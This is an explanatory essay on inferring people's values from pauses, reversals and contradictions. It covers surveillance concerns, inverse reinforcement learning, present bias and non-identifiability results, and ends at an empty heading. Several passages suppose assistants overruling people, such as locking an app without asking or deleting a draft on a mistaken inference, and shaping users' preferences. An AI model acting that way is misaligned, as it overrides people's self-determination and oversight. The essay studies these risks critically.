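# Inferring a person's values from their hesitations and contradictions without surveilling them

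## What an assistant could read in a person's behaviour, and why

Behavioural inference means drawing conclusions about a person's mind from a record of what the person does. Online shops and video services have long used it to guess what a customer will click on next. Some developers of AI assistants now want to go further and build software that uses it to work out what a person cares about and help with it before the person asks. Final choices are the obvious evidence, but people also pause, go back, delete what they wrote, and do things they had recently sworn off. These hesitations and contradictions may reveal things that the choices alone don't. They are also easy to misread, and collecting them takes a much closer record of someone's life.

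### Forty seconds at midnight

At midnight a person opens a video app, closes it, waits forty seconds and opens it again. Suppose an assistant on the phone has only that record. At least six explanations fit it, and they call for different kinds of help.

| What happened | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|
| A wish: the person wanted to watch a film and closed the app in a moment's doubt | Bring the film back, and treat midnight viewing as welcome |
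| A temptation: the person closed the app in order to sleep, then gave in | Make it easier to stay away, perhaps by offering to lock the app until morning |
| A change of mind: the person meant to sleep, remembered that tomorrow is a day off, and decided that an hour of video was fine | Go along with the latest decision and not count it as a lapse |
| A distraction: a message arrived and the person answered it | Resume the video and conclude nothing |
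| A slow phone: the app froze and the person restarted it | Report the fault and conclude nothing about the person |
| Boredom: the feed was repetitive, so the person tried another app and found it no better | Offer different videos |

An assistant could plausibly read boredom in a person's behaviour too. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), all twelve participants complained of repetitive feeds, and six coped by switching to another app. Only three pressed the "not interested" button, which is meant for this problem.

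Some of these explanations are easy to check. A crash log would reveal the slow phone, and a log of incoming messages would probably reveal the distraction. A wish and a temptation are harder to tell apart, and the difference matters more because they call for opposite actions. An assistant that mistakes temptation for a wish feeds a habit the person is trying to break, while the reverse mistake leads it to nag an adult about how to spend the evening. Temptation is even harder to tell from a change of mind, because the two differ only in what the person thought best at the moment of reopening, which no app log records.

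A longer record would help somewhat. If the same thing happens every night, temptation looks more likely, though a person can also decide afresh each night that they have earned an hour. In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), who built a system for inferring goals from screenshots, describe someone who checks whether they can afford a move to a new city and texts their partner about schools there. That person may want a settled home for their children, or may want to leave a place where they feel like an outsider. "More data or better models cannot always resolve this ambiguity", they write. Context can also change how a behaviour is read. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone juggling administrative tasks, which suggests a habit of overcommitting if the person has also been volunteering for extra duties,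 but "productive procrastination" if they have a pile of unfinished urgent work.

### Terms

A *value* is something a person cares about and would stand by on reflection, such as being rested for work or having one hour of the day to themselves. A *preference* is narrower, in that it ranks one option over another, and it may or may not express a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y".

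A *stated preference* is one a person reports in words or ratings, such as "I want to be asleep by midnight". A *revealed preference* is one an observer infers from a choice, such as the same person choosing video over sleep at one minute past midnight. Writers on AI assistants often use the terms explicit and implicit preferences instead, as *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) does.

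In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. On that definition, the person at midnight preferred to leave the app and then preferred to be in it, and there is nothing more to discover. The definition leaves no way to state the temptation reading. Most economists did not go this far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They continued to treat preferences as mental evaluations, so a choice is evidence of what someone prefers, but it can mislead.

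A *reversal* is when someone undoes or contradicts their own earlier choice. The midnight episode has two, since closing the app undid the opening and reopening it undid the closing. *Response time*, the time between seeing the options and choosing, is the measurable form of hesitation. The forty seconds may not be a response time, though they look like one. In a laboratory the clock starts when the options appear on a screen, but at home nobody knows when the person began weighing the choice, or whether they were weighing it at all.

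The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual definition of *weakness of will*, or akrasia (Greek for lack of self-control), as action against one's own better judgement. Philosophers dispute the details, but this definition is enough to separate two rows of the table. The tempted person opens the app while still thinking that sleep would be better, whereas the person who has changed their mind no longer thinks so.

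### The signals, and what someone must record to get them

An assistant needs the least data to read a person's final choices. A log entry showing that the app was open at 00:01 is enough, and so is a press of "not interested".

Measuring delays requires a timestamp on every event, including events that seem trivial. Anyone with those timestamps can later calculate a forty-second pause. *TraceMind* (2026) predicts what people take in while writing with a chatbot, using features that include the longest gap between a user's returns to the chat and the delay between copying a passage and pasting it.

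An assistant can see what a person undid only if it has a history of what they replaced, because an ordinary file holds only the result. The chat study in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) logged 17 measures for each participant and task, including backspaces, edits to messages already sent, and switches between conversations. A developer can collect this kind of signal without trying to infer what the person was thinking. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that learns from users' changes to its plans, instructs its language model to describe what the user added or deleted, and adds, "Do not infer motives."

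Abandoned drafts are more sensitive because they contain what a person decided not to share. *Self-Censorship on Facebook* (Das and Kramer, 2013) followed 3.9 million users for 17 days and found that 71% held back at least one thing they had written. According to the Benton Institute's *71% of Facebook Users Engage in 'Self-Censorship'* (2013), the study counted text as held back if someone typed more than five characters and did not post them. Outside companies can also collect unsent text. *Every Keystroke You Make* (Munir, Demir and colleagues, 2025) examined about 15,000 websites and found that 38.52% had third-party scripts that could capture keystrokes as visitors typed. On at least 3.18% of the sites, a script sent the typed text to the third party's server. Some companies sent marketing to email addresses that visitors had typed but never submitted.

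Tracking cursor movement requires sampling the pointer and the scroll position almost continuously. Munir and colleagues review earlier work that describes using such data, together with key presses, to infer that someone is hesitating over a form.

An assistant needs a microphone or camera to read a person's voice or face, and these also record anyone else in the room, even in a bedroom at night. They also record the person's body, which is harder to control than a cursor.

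Developers need not take these steps one at a time, because a program that takes screenshots all day and logs the mouse and keyboard collects everything except voice and face.

### The case for continuous reading

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) argues for such a program because users of present assistants "must still recognize when and how to ask for help", so the benefits go to people who already know how to use them. It proposes Coco, an assistant that watches the desktop and learns from what the user does next, such as taking up a suggestion, dismissing it or editing a draft. The attraction is that Coco learns without repeatedly asking.

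One reason to observe what people do as well as what they say is that they may be unable to put much of what they want into words. Zhao and colleagues say that users often struggle to articulate their needs or motivations even when asked. According to *The Invisible Mentor* (2025), people who are not experts in a program have trouble stating their goals and recalling the right terms.

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, measured the gap between what people say drives their choices and what predicts them. Fifty people made 750 choices between pairs of imagined emails, each time picking the one they would rather have an AI draft. When asked afterwards what had driven their choices, they ranked urgency first out of four factors. Urgency had no correlation with their choices, while the effort of writing the email had a correlation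 of 0.597. A rule built on the participants' own rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, and a rule built on their behaviour predicted 61.3%. Guessing the more common answer every time would have scored 55.2%, so both rules were only slightly better than guessing, and the gap between them was less than four percentage points. The participants were also choosing deliberately between two described options, so the result does not directly support inferring preferences from pauses or cursor trails.

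Asking people to describe themselves also burdens them. To give an assistant a description good enough to act on, they have to work out what they want and put it into words, and Zhao and colleagues point out that this effort would recur with each interaction. Their answers would go out of date as their wants changed, and Shao and colleagues present continuous observation as a way to keep revising the assistant's understanding of them.

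The point about change can also be an argument against watching people to infer what they want. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, agree that much of what people intend is tacit and hard to express, but add that people often start with only a vague aim and settle it while they work. Much research on AI assistants instead assumes that the user already has a fixed want to be recovered. If the person at midnight had not yet decided anything, there is no hidden decision to find in the forty seconds. Coco has a related difficulty. To learn when it should have spoken up, it searches the record for moments when the user was stuck or kept repeating an operation, and counts its silence at those moments as a mistake. But someone who repeats an operation by hand may like doing it that way, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that such moments are possible openings for help, not confirmed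 preferences.

### Russell's argument

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gives a deeper reason for looking at behaviour. People usually build AI by specifying an objective for the machine to pursue. Russell argues that outside the laboratory we have very little chance of specifying our objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a wrong objective will resist correction. He therefore proposes three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

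The uncertainty in the second principle changes what the machine should do only if it may get further evidence about our preferences, which the third principle provides. If it could never learn more, it could average over the possibilities and pursue the average, which would again be a fixed objective. In Russell's formal model, the assistance game, a person knows what they want and a robot does not. The robot starts with a probability for each possible set of wants and updates it as the person acts. A related technique, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), works backwards from behaviour to the goals that would explain it. Under suitable assumptions, the robot has no incentive to stop the person switching it off, because the person's attempt to do so is information about what they want.

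This is a strong argument for treating behaviour as evidence, but a weaker one for recording all of it. The person in an assistance game acts differently because the robot is there, and may try to teach it. Answering a question or correcting a mistake is behaviour too. The three principles don't specify how much an assistant should collect or who should keep it. Russell also lists as an open problem how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. His example is software that selects social media content and learns to make its users more predictable to get more clicks.

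### Surveillance, and four questions to ask

In a standard definition from surveillance studies, the sociologist David Lyon describes surveillance as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" for the purpose of influencing, managing, protecting or directing people (*Surveillance*, 2022). Whether something counts as surveillance therefore depends largely on its purpose. A count of app restarts is not surveillance of the person at midnight when an engineer uses it to find a bug, but it becomes surveillance when a company uses it to decide what to show that person at 00:01.

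An assistant that watches for signs of temptation in order to help someone sleep still fits Lyon's definition of surveillance, because Lyon includes protection among the purposes and says that surveillance can be about care as much as control. Surveillance also doesn't require secrecy, which Lyon associates more with spying, or a human who looks at the data. People need not feel watched either. Cotton (2026), in *Why the New Surveillance Doesn't Feel Like Surveillance at All*, argues that records of conversations with chatbots are unusually candid because talking to a machine feels private. It is less clear what to call a record that the person alone holds and uses for their own ends, such as a diary, which also involves systematic attention to personal details.

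Since the word "surveillance" alone will not settle such cases, it helps to ask of any system who holds the record, for how long, for what purpose, and whether the person can see it, correct it and stop it. These four questions condense the 29 that the sociologist Gary Marx set out about the ethics of any surveillance. The privacy guidelines of the OECD (2013), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, cover much of the same ground.

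The holder is whoever decides on the contents and use of the data, even if another firm collects or stores them, which is how the OECD defines a "data controller". For the midnight record, that might be the video company, the maker of the phone, the developer of the assistant, or the person. Time matters because one night's forty seconds show very little, but a year of such records shows a habit. The OECD's basic principles set no explicit limit on how long a holder may keep data, though *An Ethics For The New Surveillance* (Marx, 1998) cites a Canadian list of principles that includes limits on retention. The OECD does ask the holder to specify the purpose of the data no later than the moment of collection and to keep later uses compatible with it. If a log was kept for resuming a video, an advertiser would then not be free to search it for signs of poor self-control.

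A system could do well on all four and still be objectionable. Marx complained that the conventional principles offer no way to decide whether a means of collection is acceptable, and a bedroom microphone raises that problem even if its use follows those principles. He also asked whether a technique produces invalid results, and the validity of inferences from hesitations and reversals is very much in doubt.

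That doubt is one reason it matters that people can see and correct the record. In the experiments in *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user mentioned in passing, during a chat about something like organising a garage, that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. Three of the five AI models tested wrote this into their stored notes on the user every time, and the other two did so in 99% and 78% of cases. One such note also advised using gentle, reassuring language. In the same way, a frozen phone could lead an assistant to note that someone has a weakness for late-night video. Tempo, built by Sapkota and colleagues, shows people the goals it has inferred, lets them rewrite these, and treats the corrections as constraints on later inferences. Coco has a mode that lets the user turn observation off. Stopping the recording does not by itself remove what an assistant has already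 concluded, so a person may need to be able to correct those conclusions as well as stop the recording.

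## What mathematical theory says about inconsistent choices

Suppose the assistant has recorded every time the person opened or closed the video app around midnight for a year. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the technique of working backwards from behaviour to goals, lets researchers check mathematically whether such a record can settle if the person is following a wish or giving in to temptation. The answer depends less on the amount of data than on what the observer, whether a person or a program, assumes about how people decide.

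### Working backwards from choices

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a *state* is the situation a person is in, such as midnight with the app closed, and an *action* is something they can do there, such as opening the app or leaving it closed. A *reward function* gives each action in each state a number for how much the person wants it. A *planner* is the process, rational or not, that turns those wants into actions. The observer sees only the states and actions, so they have to assume a planner to work out the reward function.

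If the observer assumes that people always take the best action, a single slip contradicts the assumption. Most work on IRL therefore assumes *noisy rationality*, meaning that people choose better options more often but make random errors. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, write it like this:

P(action) ∝ exp(α × expected utility)

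The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The expected utility of an action is its immediate reward plus the rewards the person expects to follow from it. The number α sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When α is zero, they choose at random, and as it grows, they come closer to always choosing the best option.

With only two options, the odds of choosing video over sleep are exp(α × the difference in utility). If α is 1 and video is worth one unit more than sleep, the person opens the app on 73% of nights. If video is worth two units more, they open it on 88%. IRL reverses the calculation. If someone opens the app on 25 nights out of 30, the odds are 5 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6, so the observer concludes that video is worth about 1.6 units more than sleep and treats the five nights of sleep as random errors.

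The person may have regretted all 25 of those nights, but the formula doesn't account for regret. Each lapse raises the estimated reward of video, and a longer record of lapses makes the observer more confident. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, simulated a dieter torn between a donut and a kale smoothie. Even with plenty of data, standard IRL concluded that the dieter liked donuts, which would lead an assistant relying on that conclusion to offer the dieter more of them.

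Economists have long used the same formula to estimate preferences, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields. But economists usually interpret the randomness differently, assuming that the person makes the best choice every time, for reasons the observer can't fully see. On that reading, the five nights of sleep weren't errors, and perhaps the person had early meetings. Both interpretations lead to the same formula, so the observer can't tell from the choices alone which is right.

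The method can work well when people have little reason to regret what they do. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers used 110 million trips to infer what travellers want from a route, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Travellers give the app their destination, but the midnight assistant also has to infer what the person wants to achieve.

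### A model that allows for temptation

Evans and colleagues tried to fix the problem by giving the observer a better model of how people plan, one that includes *present bias*. This is the tendency to give extra weight to what is available now, which leads people to make plans and later abandon them. They model it with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward by 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay and k sets how strongly the person discounts the future.

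If k is 1 and delay is measured in days, a person choosing between $100 now and $110 tomorrow values the $110 at 110/2, or $55, and takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, the $100 is worth 100/31, or $3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or $3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. But after 30 days they face the original choice and switch to the $100. A k of 1 is extreme, but any k above 0.1 produces the same reversal in this example.

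The usual alternative in IRL is exponential discounting, which shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every day of delay. It never causes such a reversal, because moving both payments a month closer raises their values by the same factor. Skalse and Abate (2025) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* that it is the only form of discounting that never causes one.

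The choices of a person with present bias also depend on whether they anticipate it. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two people looking for lunch on a grid of streets. Alice is *naive*, meaning that she expects to weigh things later as she does now. She takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Beth is *sophisticated*, meaning that she predicts her later choices correctly, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. At midnight, Alice would close the app and trust herself to leave it closed, while Beth would charge the phone in another room.

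Alice's route is informative because it makes little sense whichever lunch she wanted. If she had wanted a donut all along, she could have gone to a branch of the same chain nearer to where she started, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. Closing and reopening the app is somewhat similar, since a person who simply wanted to watch had no reason to close it.

To draw such conclusions automatically, Evans and colleagues wrote a program that considers many possible people, each with a set of wants, beliefs about which places are open, a level of random error, a strength of discounting, and a type (naive, sophisticated or free of present bias). The program calculates how probable the observed route would be for each person, then uses Bayes' rule to combine that with the person's prior probability. Given Alice's route, the two main possibilities are that she chooses very erratically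 or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut shop, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donut shop.

If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have taken the detour to avoid temptation, or she may have walked to the noodle shop without knowing it was closed and settled for the cafe. The program therefore has to infer her wants, beliefs and biases together, because its conclusion about one affects its conclusions about the others.

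In the most striking example, the same person eats at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once, after taking Beth's detour. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the person prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as an error. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, which is only slightly better than even. This probability depends on the starting assumptions, and rises if the program initially treats very erratic behaviour as less likely. Such a result would be a weak basis for overruling two choices out of three.

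### What human judges made of the same lunches

In the first experiment by Evans and colleagues, 120 people rated several explanations of these routes from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding it highest for Beth's. But they had a good deal of help, because they knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had seen two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe.

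The second experiment left out the earlier trips and didn't tell people whether the walker was well informed. Thirty-one people wrote explanations for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. They now gave false beliefs and ordinary preferences as explanations more often than present bias, and the program's calculations also favoured them. One participant suggested that the walker didn't know there was a closer donut shop. So people don't automatically see odd behaviour as a lapse. They need some background first, and an assistant that needed the same background would have to keep a longer record or ask.

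In the third experiment, 50 people saw the two donut lunches and the one cafe lunch, and 54% concluded that the walker preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues call this a majority and give a margin of 7 percentage points. But the usual 95% margin for 50 people answering once each is about 14 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It still suggests that many people don't simply count choices.

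Agreement with human judges is also a limited test of accuracy. Alice and Beth are invented, so they have no real wants to check the judges' or the program's answers against. If the judges share a mistaken habit of reading temptation into certain behaviour, a program that agrees with them will make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for future work.

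### When the observer knows the bias exactly

Knowing exactly how biased a person is may not remove the remaining uncertainty about what they want. Skalse and Abate found that even when the observer knows the planner exactly, including the strength of the discounting, the person's wants can fail to be *identifiable*, which means that no amount of data would determine them.

Skalse and Abate use the example of a gym, where buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits +30 and going home 0. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the plan to buy and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so a naive person buys the membership. Once they have it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy. They also add a *resolute* person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

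The right-hand column below shows a second person, whose wants are quite different from the naive person's. This person likes owning a membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gets nothing from its benefits.

| | Wants to get fit | Wants to be a member |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | +1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward from the benefits | +30 | 0 |
| Value of the best plan before buying | 1 | 1 |
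| Value of exercising after buying | −1 | −1 |
| Best course without discounting | Buy and exercise, for a total of 13 | Buy and go home, for a total of 1 |

The two people behave identically if both are naive. Even their random errors would be equally frequent, because every choice has the same value for both. Yet a coach who encourages both to exercise helps the first do what they would want without the bias, but pushes the second into something they don't want.

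Skalse and Abate proved that in almost any environment with a limited number of steps, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour under one form of discounting but calls for a different course of action under another. The main condition is that the two forms discount the next step by different amounts. An assistant meant to help a person with temptation has to work out what they would choose without the bias, and their behaviour may not contain that information.

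It is similarly hard to infer present bias from when someone completes a task, such as a form left until the day before the deadline. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, modeled a task whose net benefit varies randomly from day to day. A person without any bias may sensibly wait for a better day, and becomes less choosy as the deadline approaches. They proved that any pattern in which people become more likely to finish as the deadline nears is compatible with any degree of present bias, given a suitable spread of daily benefits. An observer therefore can't tell from a last-minute rush how biased someone is without also knowing something about what the task was worth to them each day.

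### Any behaviour fits any wants

Evans and colleagues considered only people who try to get what they want and fail in a few familiar ways. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could conclude without that restriction. They imagined an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible state, so that missing data couldn't be the problem.

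Their first result is that every reward function can fit every possible record of behaviour. The very short proof pairs the reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces the behaviour the observer has recorded. Even a reward function on which the person wants above everything to be exhausted at work would then fit the record perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, doesn't rule out a planner that ignores what the person wants, however contrived that planner seems. The razor does help scientists with many similar puzzles. If the sun has risen every day so far, "it rises every day" is simpler than "it rises every day until next Tuesday". But Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward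 function, and they found three absurd explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be. Here is how each one explains the person who closes the app at midnight and reopens it forty seconds later.

| Explanation | What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing: every action has a reward of 0 | They follow a fixed list of actions, which happens to include closing the app and reopening it |
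| Perfectly satisfied | To do exactly what they do at each moment: close the app, wait forty seconds, then open it | They always take the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Perfectly self-defeating | To do anything except what they actually do | They always take the action with the lowest immediate reward |

All three explanations in the table are within a few lines of the shortest explanation possible. Running the planner of any explanation that fits on its reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Given that description, a programmer needs only a few more lines to turn it into any of the three explanations. For the indifferent person, those lines amount to "do what the description says".

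We can't even use simplicity to tell a person's real wants from their exact opposites. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the correct explanation, and have the planner reverse the signs back before it does anything else, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a few symbols. For example, if a person wants to sleep and is bad at it, an explanation in which they want to stay awake and are bad at that fits the same behaviour and is about as simple.

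Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. A realistic account of someone's biases must be detailed enough to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about what is rational, which vary between cultures and sometimes change when a person hears an argument. The main result doesn't need the conjecture, because even if the correct explanation were just as short as the absurd ones, simplicity would give no reason to choose it.

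Some technical workarounds exist, but they help little. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language that expresses the correct explanation in a single symbol, but only if they already knew that explanation. Accounting for a program's running time makes no important difference either. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude the explanations in the table, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect other absurd ones to pass.

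If an assistant knew nothing about the planner, then whatever it did, some set of wants consistent with the person's recorded behavior would make its actions at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. Watching the person in more situations wouldn't remove this danger, because the theorem holds even for an observer who has seen how the person acts in every situation.

But people do read one another's wants, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they include views about what counts as a sensible choice and what someone is likely to want. Evans and colleagues' program has such assumptions built in. It excludes the possibility that a person is perfectly self-defeating, and it couldn't have reached its 0.59 without that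 restriction. So the theorem doesn't rule out inferring values from behaviour, but the observer needs assumptions that the record of behaviour can't provide.

### Pauses as evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies when the record includes pauses as well as choices. The forty-second pause seems to reveal something about the struggle behind the decision, and enough pauses might seem to separate temptation from a wish, but formally a pause is just another action. If we divide the evening into seconds and add "wait" to the list of things the person can do, the midnight episode consists of closing the app, waiting forty times and opening it. What the person does next may depend on how long they have already waited, but the theorem's set-up allows the state to include the whole history.

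The absurd explanations can also account for pauses. The indifferent person is following a longer list of actions, and the perfectly satisfied person wants to wait for exactly forty seconds. The same explanations can accommodate deleted drafts, cursor movements and bedroom camera footage. These data may help an observer predict what the person will do next, but to learn what the person values, the observer also needs an assumption about what a pause means. In the drift-diffusion model, for example, evidence for each option builds up noisily until the person has enough to decide.

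Armstrong and Mindermann describe a case in which knowing how someone decides would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting so confidently that he may have a better one. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants to win the money and has calculated from the cards that Bob is probably bluffing. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his manner that he has the stronger hand. She wants opposite things in the two cases but takes the same action. Seeing the steps of her reasoning would help distinguish them, because it would show whether she was calculating from the cards or studying Bob's face. Even then, an observer would have to know that a given process in her brain was a calculation about cards.

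Hesitation might offer a rough glimpse of such processes. In a short post, *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong observes that people can grimace and hesitate when they claim a value they obviously don't have. He suggests that people carry a model of their own values, so lying about these feels like lying about a fact and produces the same signs. A developer could therefore train an AI to recognise lies about facts, then run it on people's statements about their values. The proposal rests on the normative assumption, which Armstrong states openly, that the two kinds of lie look alike.

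He reports no test of the idea, and there are reasons to doubt it. A reader commented under the post that many people sincerely believe they hold values they don't act on, so there may be no lie to detect. Someone might also hesitate because the question is embarrassing, or because they have never thought about it. Since the evidence is in faces and voices, the method would need a camera or a microphone. It would also apply only to what people say about their values, so it wouldn't help with the person at midnight, who hasn't said anything.

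### Learning the biases from data

An observer who must assume something should ideally assume as little as possible. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude instead that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

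Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues had to make some assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. In one version of their method, the observer also knows what the person wants in some of the tasks and can learn the person's biases from those. In the other, the observer doesn't know in advance what the person wants in any task, but assumes that the person is close to rational. Both versions model the person's planning with a neural network and adjust it to fit the person's behaviour.

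They tested the methods on simulated people moving around small grids, some of them naive, sophisticated, short-sighted or overconfident. The score was the reward a perfect planner would collect for the person by acting on the inferred wants, as a percentage of the maximum. The average score was 67% when the observer assumed perfect rationality and 80% when it assumed noisy rationality. Learning the biases raised the average to 86% when no wants were known beforehand and to about 90% when some were. The gains were largest for simulated people who were both erratic and prone to present bias.

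In the version without known wants, Shah and colleagues also removed the assumption that the person is close to rational. The score fell to about 3%, or slightly below zero with a different training procedure. The method could still fit the behaviour, but the wants it inferred were useless, which is roughly what one would expect from the theorem.

Flexibility also reduced accuracy when the simulated person was perfectly rational. An exact planner with the right assumption scored 98%, while the learned planners scored about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Neural networks have improved a great deal since 2019, so this problem may be smaller now. But a better network wouldn't remove the need for known wants or an assumption of near-rationality, because that need comes from the theorem. For a real person, the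 natural way to get known wants is to ask. The assistant might ask on a few evenings whether the person was glad to have stayed up, and use the answers to interpret the other evenings, although this works only if the answers are reliable.

### When biases help the observer

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an observer may learn more about what a person wants if that person is biased than if they are perfectly rational. In one example, a driver who plans well ahead merges into traffic between the same two cars whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver swerves off the road to overtake if they care a lot about speed and merges normally if they don't care, so an observer can infer how much the driver wants to go fast only if the driver is short-sighted.

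In that simulation, there were four possible sets of wants. Watching the driver with the shortest planning horizon gave the observer about half the information needed to identify the right set, while watching the driver with the longest gave almost none. In random environments, with enough data, every type of bias except one could, at some strength, make a person's wants easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's. The exception was giving losses too much weight relative to gains.

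The person who opens, closes and reopens a video at midnight may be informative in the same way. Someone who went to sleep on time every night would give no sign of how much the video tempted them. Going back and forth suggests that both sleep and the video matter to this person, if the observer is right that reopening it was a lapse.

Chan and colleagues' result depends on that condition, because their observer had the correct model of the bias. They also studied *misspecification*, which means using a wrong model of how the person decides. When the observer treated a biased person as noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. But the observer often didn't need to know the exact strength of the bias. Knowing that a person was short-sighted was much better than assuming noisy rationality, even if the observer was wrong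 about how short-sighted they were.

All these people were simulated because, as Chan and colleagues explain, checking an inference about a real person requires knowing what that person truly wants. A researcher could work that out from the person's behaviour or statements, but either method requires an assumption about the person's biases. If that assumption is wrong, the check will be wrong too.

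A model of someone's biases also gives an assistant a reason to overrule that person. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that pursues what it infers a person wants and can change the person's behavior. If the person isn't perfectly rational, the machine can get a better result by taking over their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their mathematics can't represent self-determination. An assistant that correctly models the midnight person's temptation might therefore lock the app every night without asking, and under their mathematics this would count as an improvement.

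### Work from 2026

Some researchers have recently looked for weaker assumptions that still rule out a useful number of explanations. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) suppose that the observer watches several people with a common goal and knows a limit on how far each person's performance falls short of the best possible. Each limit rules out any reward function under which that person would be doing worse than the limit allows. Adding people can only narrow the possibilities, and Kim and colleagues proved that the observer can sometimes identify the right behaviour even if nobody in the group comes close to it.

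However, the method can never rule out a reward function that values everything equally, because no choice can fall short of it, so the observer needs another rule to exclude it. Someone also has to supply the limits, and if they overestimate how well a person chooses, the method may rule out the correct reward function. It isn't obvious how to apply this to one person's private life. An assistant might treat the same person when rested and when tired as two people with a common goal, but it would have to know how much worse the person chooses when tired.

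*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models a person who is still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who might try several genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. This partly addresses the worry that people often settle their aims as they go, although the model still assumes that the viewer has fixed preferences to discover. The paper compares two assumptions about how the viewer learns. Under the weaker one, the viewer's choices become as good on average as always taking the best option. The observer can then learn which option is best, but is not guaranteed to learn how much the viewer likes the others. Under the stronger one, the viewer is noisily rational and their estimates of the options' values become accurate over time. The observer can then recover the relative value of every option, because the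 viewer's continuing errors show how close the alternatives are in value.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied real people, whose foresight varies with the situation. It used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Standard IRL assumes that people look ahead indefinitely. The paper's method instead combines several planners that look different distances ahead, and estimates from the situation how much weight to give each. On episodes held out of the training data, it predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for the standard method.

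Predictions improved because of a better model of how people plan. The reward function, which represents what participants wanted, was consistent with the one the standard method had found. Measures of planning depth also correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsivity. An assistant that models people's planning to understand what they want could therefore end up with information about their mental health, which they may be much less willing to share.

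## What mathematical theory says about pauses

Researchers in psychology and neuroscience usually interpret pauses with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, people decide faster when they prefer one option more strongly, so the length of a pause roughly measures the strength of their preference. But people in the model also pause out of caution, which has nothing to do with what they want.

### How the model works

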